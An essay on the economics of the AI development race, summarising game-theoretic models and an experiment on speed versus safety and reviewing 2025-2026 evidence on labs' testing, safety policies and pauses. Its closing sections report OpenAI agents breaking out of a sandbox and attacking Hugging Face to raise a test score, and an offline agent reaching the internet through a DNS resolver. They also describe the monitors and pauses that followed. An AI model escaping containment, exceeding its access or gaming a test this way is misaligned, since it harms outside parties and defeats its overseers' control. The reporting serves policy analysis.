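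Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can compare their public AI systems every few weeks, so they are closer to the model's public-information case than to its other two, although each also has systems its rivals can't test. The size of the lead matters most in that case, and their leads are small. But in the model, precautions only slow a team down. A developer whose customers pay for reliability would give up less by being careful, at least about faults that customers can see.

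### Racing when winning is worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

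To isolate the effect of competition, the three researchers keep the industry's total money and computing power fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, competition makes AGI so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In an account of the research from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

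Suppose five firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 60 percent chance of being catastrophic. Every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner gains 100 otherwise. The expected payoff from AGI is 40 − 60 = −20, even for the winner. A firm that stays in the race has a one in five chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 8 − 60 = −52. If it leaves and the other four continue at the same risk, its expected payoff is −60. Leaving is therefore better only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points.

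*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, which accounts for the value of waiting before investing. It identifies a "suicide region" of conditions under which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. A firm that holds back from building AGI gets no protection from a catastrophe that a rival causes, whereas in nuclear deterrence a government that holds back can hope its enemy will do the same. The paper also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment.

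If this account is right, company leaders who call for regulation while investing billions in AI may be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can want industry-wide rules because they would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

However, limits on computing power could increase risk when there are few competitors. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, extra resources can make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three researchers also see merit in a cautious public project.

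### How much delay will a racing developer accept?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure on developers to hurry. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

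Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In the baseline version, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. But slower research also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous, so delay helps only if the gain in safety outweighs the added exposure. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

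Gan's central result uses these symbols:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, which one developer wins. *B* is what every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. Gan sets Π at three times *B*.
- π is the prize as a share of everything at stake for the industry, Π / (Π + *NB*).
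- κ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- *V* is the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard. If that hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

Suppose the developers are level and one of them considers finishing a month earlier.

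1. Its own system carries 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so hurrying raises the total by *V*/*N*. A catastrophe would wipe out the developer's payoff, so its expected payoff falls in the same proportion.
2. It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth *r*.
3. Its chance of the prize rises by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². The developer's expected payoff without a catastrophe is Π/*N* + *B*, and in proportion to that, the better odds are worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
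4. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains: *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A developer will delay another month only if doing so would cut the hazard by at least this much. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together and one of them still wins the prize, so the industry loses only *r* by delaying, and the hurdle is 0.25 percent.

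| | π | *Nr* (% a month) | κ(*N* − 1)π (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four developers | 0.43 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

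A fifth developer leaves the probability at 81 percent, because four already put everything except the fixed safety share into research.

With three developers, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent if they all delayed for another month. But none of them gains by contributing its share of that delay.

Part of the reason is the hazard externality, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores. A developer that counts only one third of the hazard acts as if delay were three times as bad, which turns *r* into 3*r*. This adds only 0.5 percentage points to the hurdle, compared with 7.5 from the contest for the prize. But the externality matters more than those figures suggest, because ignoring two thirds of the hazard also triples the effect of the contest. If each developer counted all the hazard from its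 own research but still competed for the prize, the hurdle would fall to 2.75 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 33 percent. If the prize no longer depended on speed but the hazard externality remained, the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent.

The common rule in the table nearly bans capability research for almost six years. Gan chose it to maximise the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out what everyone else would gain from AI or lose in a catastrophe. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most a year leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

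### Publication, restraint and audits

Open publication removes the race in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately and in full, all of them would build on the same knowledge. One developer's research would bring the finish closer for everyone, so nobody could get ahead. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each developer's work would change the shared hazard and the shared finishing date in the same proportion. Each developer would therefore weigh the two as the whole industry does, and choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

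Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is consistent with this. A team hurries when it knows a rival is close behind, but it has nothing to gain by hurrying if it has all of the rival's findings.

Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short in three ways. A delay before publishing gives a developer a head start, private research gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also considers only the hazards of catastrophic failure and loss of control. It leaves out people who would use the published findings to build weapons, which is a serious omission for anyone considering the policy.

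One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of three slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of the improvement comes from the third of the hazard that the slower developer itself contributes. If the others had not responded, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

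When one developer holds back, whether its rivals slow at all depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every developer keeps anyway, rivals may respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm's credible commitment to caution would slow its competitors.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, each would still gain as much by finishing first, and better safety would make speed less dangerous. Each would therefore raise its research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with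 the same safety share.

Audits alone don't slow this race, but they could still do a lot of good. The fall to 54 percent is about as large as the benefit of having two developers instead of three. The model doesn't include an auditor who can stop a training run or block a release, and such an auditor would limit speed as well.

### What Gan's numbers rest on

The figures for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. Gan then chose κ so that three developers would race at that speed. The figures for other numbers of developers and for the common rule are results of the model, but they depend on these assumptions.

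With a starting probability of 25 percent, racing is still more dangerous than the common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. Below a starting probability of about 12 percent, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make developers go faster than that. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though for risks that do not depend on an 18-month takeoff. There is also no value of κ that fits if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

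Another limit of Gan's model is that developers can't change the share of computing power they give to safety research. Competition can make them hurry, but it can't make them cut safety research, and such cuts are the main worry in the other two models. If Gan's developers could choose the share, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because customers bring them no income in the model, whereas real companies need that income.

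The third choice has the most effect on how many developers are best. In the baseline, each developer accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so adding a developer creates no extra danger if everyone keeps the same pace. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it oddly implies that when a fourth developer joins three others, the hazard from each of the original three falls by a quarter, even though their systems haven't changed.

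Gan therefore also tries a fixed hazard for each developer, equal to a third of the total for three. The hurdle becomes

3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

The hazard that a developer takes into account no longer shrinks as rivals join, but its share of the prize still does, and beyond three developers the smaller share outweighs the extra competition. The hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Five developers therefore race no harder than two, but together they create two and a half times as much hazard. In all of Gan's calibrated cases, total risk rises with each added developer, from one up to five.

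Which rule is more realistic depends partly on whether developers' systems would fail together. If they share a flaw, another developer may add little danger, but if their flaws are separate, each new developer adds another chance of catastrophe. However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds in a model of two firms that more similar risks make a premature release more likely. Releasing first is worth most when the rival's system would also have been safe enough to sell, and if one of two similar systems is safe, the other probably is too.

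### When a third competitor makes the race safer

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes that more developers can mean less safety, unlike the later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In this model, every developer ends up with a product, and stronger products are more likely to win. Developers can make their products stronger by loosening the restrictions on them, but if anyone loosens them beyond some unknown point, there is a catastrophe for all. The least careful developer therefore determines the risk for everyone. The others have no reason to be stricter, because their products would be less likely to win and no one would be safer.

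A single developer would be the most careful, and two are the worst case. Beyond two, each additional developer makes the best stable outcome safer or leaves it unchanged, provided the prize is no larger than a developer's loss in a catastrophe. Taking a little extra risk may be enough to beat one rival but is less likely to beat four. And as Polborn notes, a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer no matter how many others it harms.

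In one of Polborn's examples, a catastrophe is ten times as bad for a developer as winning is good, and small differences in strength usually decide who wins. The formula gives a probability of catastrophe of 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three and 32 percent with five. These are the best outcomes that competition can sustain. It can always sustain a worse outcome too, in which every developer takes the maximum risk because the others do.

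The result also assumes that newcomers are no more eager to win than existing developers. Only the most eager developer matters, and a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one. If one of the five developers valued winning twice as much as the others, the probability of catastrophe would be 48 percent, higher than with the original two.

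## When do rivals slow down without being forced to?

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. But each developer in that model picks one pace and keeps it. Real companies can watch one another and change speed, so one can slow down on the condition that the others do too.

Some company leaders say they would like to slow down if their rivals did too. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who publicly called for slower development in September, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very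 hard to get.

### Two firms that share one disaster

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them. Their model works as follows:

1. Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).
2. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
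3. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good.
4. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger, profits grow at α − β when both race.

Pacing here means both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold. If they start level with each other and with the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)] times a firm's current yearly profit, where *r* is the discount rate. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing forever is worth 1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ] times that profit.

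If *r* is 0.10, α − β is 0.04 and *g* is 0.5, pacing is worth 12.5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years of current profit at a hazard of 1 percent a year, the same as pacing at 2 percent, and 11.1 years at 3 percent.

A hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to about a 10 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and disaster becomes almost certain if the race goes on long enough. The firms treat this hazard as low enough to accept because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be willing to slow down at a lower hazard.

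These figures compare what the firms would earn if they moved together. Testing for equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour alone, also requires the separate values of α and β. When both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)α of its own growth but avoids (1 − *g*)β of damage from its rival. A firm that slows alone loses the same growth without reducing the damage from its rival.

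If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, slowing together costs each firm 2 percentage points of growth a year, while slowing alone costs 5. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two costs:

- **Below 2 percent, the firms race.** A firm that races forever earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does, because the rival can neither overtake it nor add to the risk. When that is more than pacing would pay, no promise to pace will hold.
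- **Between 2 and 5 percent, they may race or pace.** Each firm prefers pacing if the other paces, but keeps racing if it expects the other to race.
- **Above 5 percent, only pacing lasts.** The danger is so great that a firm with a small lead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms slow. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. But one firm can't establish this arrangement just by slowing down, because its rival may keep racing.

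Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard at which pacing becomes possible falls from 2 percent to 0.8 percent, because a firm loses less by keeping to the safe speed.

Whether firms choose to slow down also depends on where they start. If both are already above the threshold, they lose growth by pausing and remain exposed until safety catches up. In this example, at a 3 percent hazard, they would rather keep racing if catching up would take more than about 2.6 years. So firms that delay slowing down may eventually no longer want to.

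The model assumes that both firms know the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. A developer that believes the hazard is 1 percent will race even if its rival believes it is 3 percent and would gladly slow down.

### Hidden models

A promise to slow down means little if a firm can break it without its rival noticing, and developers have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn about the model only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead, which it keeps even if its rival later finds out and races too.

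Pacing fails at a low hazard however short the lag is, and it can last at a high hazard however long the lag is. At hazards in between, it can last only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest lag at which pacing can last is 4.8 years at a hazard of 3 percent, but only about five months at 2.1 percent. AI development may move much faster than this example. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, those limits would fall to about six months and two weeks.

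A developer could therefore benefit from revealing its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. They give the research organisation METR as an example. If rivals trust the evaluator's reports, they can respond to a secret sprint sooner, which makes sprinting less attractive.

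In the model, a hidden system does no harm until the firm deploys it, which may understate the problem. In reality, a company could lose control of a system it uses only internally, and secrecy would then hide that danger as well as the company's lead.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists study firms that cannot resume development once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a predictable point, though competition can still take them further than a single firm would go. In one example, two rivals take the technology almost twice as far, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, the first to stop would lose ground for a long time before its rival responded, so both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

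Faster news doesn't always help if the firms distrust each other. In another example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. When news is slow, the two can still agree to stop at the same moment. When it is somewhat faster, each prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop, so neither does. Restraint becomes possible again only when the delay in news is about a quarter of the length at which restraint broke down. A firm can then risk stopping first because a willing rival would soon follow. The example assumes an extreme hazard, but it suggests that a small increase in openness could do harm even when a large increase would help.

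### Releasing too early or too late

A firm that has built a system must still decide when to release it. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms each choose whether to release a system now or test it for a period first. An early release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is unsafe. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

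Suppose each system has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe release costs a firm as much as a safe one earns in a period. A firm that releases alone can expect an immediate loss of 4 percent of that amount. If tests are also perfect, the firms would earn more in total by waiting. But if both systems are safe, which has a 36 percent chance in this example, a firm that released first and alone has a larger market share later.

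| Share the first firm keeps | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.071 | Both release now |
| 60% | 0.036 | Both release now, or both wait |
| 55% | 0.018 | Both wait |

At 70 percent, the gain outweighs the loss of 0.04, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. At 60 percent, releasing early isn't worthwhile if the other firm waits. But if the other firm releases early, the two split the market and each expects to lose only 0.02, so releasing early becomes worthwhile. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off if both waited, but neither wants to wait alone.

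Similarity between rivals' systems makes a premature release more likely when tests are good, but it can make one less likely when tests are poor. If two systems share the same flaws, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by waiting to see what happens to its rival's.

For example, suppose two firms have identical systems with a 62 percent chance of being unsafe, and tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems. Suppose also that the first firm to release keeps 55 percent of the market. The firms would expect a total profit of 0.14 if at least one released now, but only 0.06 if both waited. However, a firm that released first alone would expect to lose 0.03, while the other would expect to gain 0.17 by watching what happened. Each firm therefore waits for the other to go first, and neither releases.

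As the danger rises, the firms' problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. If the first firm keeps 70 percent of the market and an unsafe release costs as much as a safe one earns, the firms may release too early when the chance of an unsafe system is between 50 and 58 percent. Between 58 and 73 percent, they may wait longer than is best for their joint profit. Above 73 percent, they wait, which is best for them. Higher liability would lower all these thresholds, because an unsafe release would cost more.

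Waiting "too long" here means too long for the firms. If an unsafe system would do enormous damage to other people, the public is better off when both firms wait, unless later harm counts for much more than harm now. Learning from a rival's release is also a poor way to discover a catastrophic flaw. The model assumes that withdrawing a system prevents further damage, but that may not be true if the system has escaped control or people have already downloaded its weights.

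### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that firms calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each company chose a safe step, which moved it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5 and earned more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

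Unsafe steps put a player's own earnings at risk only if that player won or tied. A winning or tied player who had chosen unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved that risk.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe, they would expect 61 units in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Mutual caution was much better in the two riskier groups. But a single unsafe step was enough to beat a cautious rival, and even in the 90 percent group, a player who took only one would expect about 99 units.

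Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60. They also expected people's choices among gambles to predict how they would play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is hard to interpret, because the researchers collected the groups' data at different times and from different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

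Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

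The experiment offers some evidence that unsafe choices can spread between rivals even if neither has a particular taste for risk. It is much weaker evidence about how companies behave. A company has a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it stands to gain or lose far more than £2. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Unsafe players endangered only themselves, whereas the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's models threatens both firms and gives them a shared reason to hold back. The players also saw each other's choices after every round, so they could respond to caution as quickly as to risk. A developer can't do that if its rival's most important choices concern models the rival keeps hidden.

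## Has competition weakened safety at AI companies?

In 2025 and 2026, some AI companies shortened safety tests, failed to publish safety reports or weakened their promises, but two training pauses also delayed OpenAI's research. In some of these cases, people at the companies said competition was the reason. Their statements are evidence that competition affected safety, but a company could also blame rivals for a decision it would have made anyway.

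### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, a model released in April 2025, had less than a week. The newspaper, which spoke to eight people who knew the process, linked the change to pressure on OpenAI to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. Both accounts may be partly right. Automation speeds up existing checks but helps less in finding abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

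The most specific accusation comes from a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, because Google was due to present new AI products the next day, and that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. These allegations are not court findings.

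Outside testers also worked under tight limits in 2026. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access for its September evaluation of the next version, Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.

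METR blamed the June result on a shortage of hard tasks, not a lack of time. But writing harder tasks also takes time, and models improve in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem with biological risk. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so passing them no longer shows much. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. A developer without rivals could wait for the results without falling behind, but it might not choose to, because its customers and investors would still want a better model.

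### Late and missing safety reports

Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. The company said the early version was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, released Grok 4. It published a safety report about six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company for not releasing one.

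None of the three companies gave competition as the reason for reporting late. Haste could explain the delays, but so could indifference, since no American law required a report at the time. A late report also doesn't prove that the tests were late. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. If they now publish on time, that will show that a common rule works, whatever caused the earlier delays.

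### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

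In this case, rivalry is clearly the reason. The clause doesn't lower any safeguards until OpenAI invokes it, and its conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But they only require OpenAI to be somewhat stricter than the developer that triggered the clause. If every careful company adopted the same rule, one careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

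Anthropic had a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, and it changed the policy much more in 2026. In the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

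Anthropic named competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. The current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused while others went ahead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

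But Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected rivals to behave badly, not because pausing had already harmed it. Competition can therefore weaken a policy before any competitor acts recklessly.

The company gave other reasons too. It had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous, and governments had become less interested in regulation. Some of the later requirements were also beyond any single company, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible". A developer without rivals could not have met that standard either, but it could have waited until somebody found a way, as the old pledge required.

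Some defenders of the change think the first policy was badly designed. Mowshowitz reports in a critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Holden Karnofsky advocated the revision because he considered the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in favour of the new version, argues that the design should have been far less ambitious from the start. If these defenders are right, Anthropic might have rewritten the policy even without competitors. But the company's own text puts the collective action problem first.

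Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
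| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover the case that people who fear a race worry about most, in which a competitor is both close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

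Anthropic also tightened parts of the policy in 2026. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a report. The same update reduced the number of employees entitled to see the full text, which Anthropic attributed to the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

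### The autumn 2026 releases

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier models. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps Amodei proposed: outside evaluators embedded in every company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and then cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed that AI should slow down.

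Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new versions of their best models that month.

Many insiders blame competition for this gap between words and actions. In a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international system for slowing AI. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. These employees know their workplaces better than outsiders do, but Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. The petition therefore isn't fully independent of the companies, and it gives them an excuse for not slowing down.

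Investors are another source of pressure. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's call, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. A company without rivals would also have shareholders, but they would have less reason to fear that it would permanently lose its customers because of a delay.

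Faster research could also explain the faster releases. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A developer whose models improve twice as fast can release new ones more often, even if it tests each one as carefully as before.

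Rivals' releases affect companies' plans. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in an OpenAI memo and postponed other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. The memo was about product quality, and it doesn't show that OpenAI shortened any safety test.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also stopped important work several times in 2026, while its rivals carried on. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed.

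A much more serious incident came to light on July 20. Thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI confirmed that rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without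 a person guiding each step.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, as were many smaller jobs. Automated monitors watched all training and testing that gave its stronger models access to tools. Staff were supposed to pause the work if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being watched.

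The new controls soon failed. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI again stopped running its most capable models. The pause lasted until October 1. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

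Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, a long time in an industry where Google's best model rose from tenth place to first in under two months. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described pausing as a competitive disadvantage. Yet in mid-November its best public model was only three points behind Anthropic's on the Intelligence Index. The pauses did not remove OpenAI from the leading group, although it might have been first without them.

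The pauses show that a company can stop for safety while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that it will stop in time, because the main ones followed incidents. Before July, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most dangerous but not every run in which models used tools. A company in a hurry would be tempted to avoid a 20 percent overhead, but OpenAI has not said that speed or expense was why it left some runs unmonitored.

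OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to the wider public's safety. Its agents had attacked other companies and government websites, which exposed it to lawsuits. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI would have had less reason to stop for a risk that mostly threatened outsiders and had not yet caused a scandal.

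### Models held back and money spent

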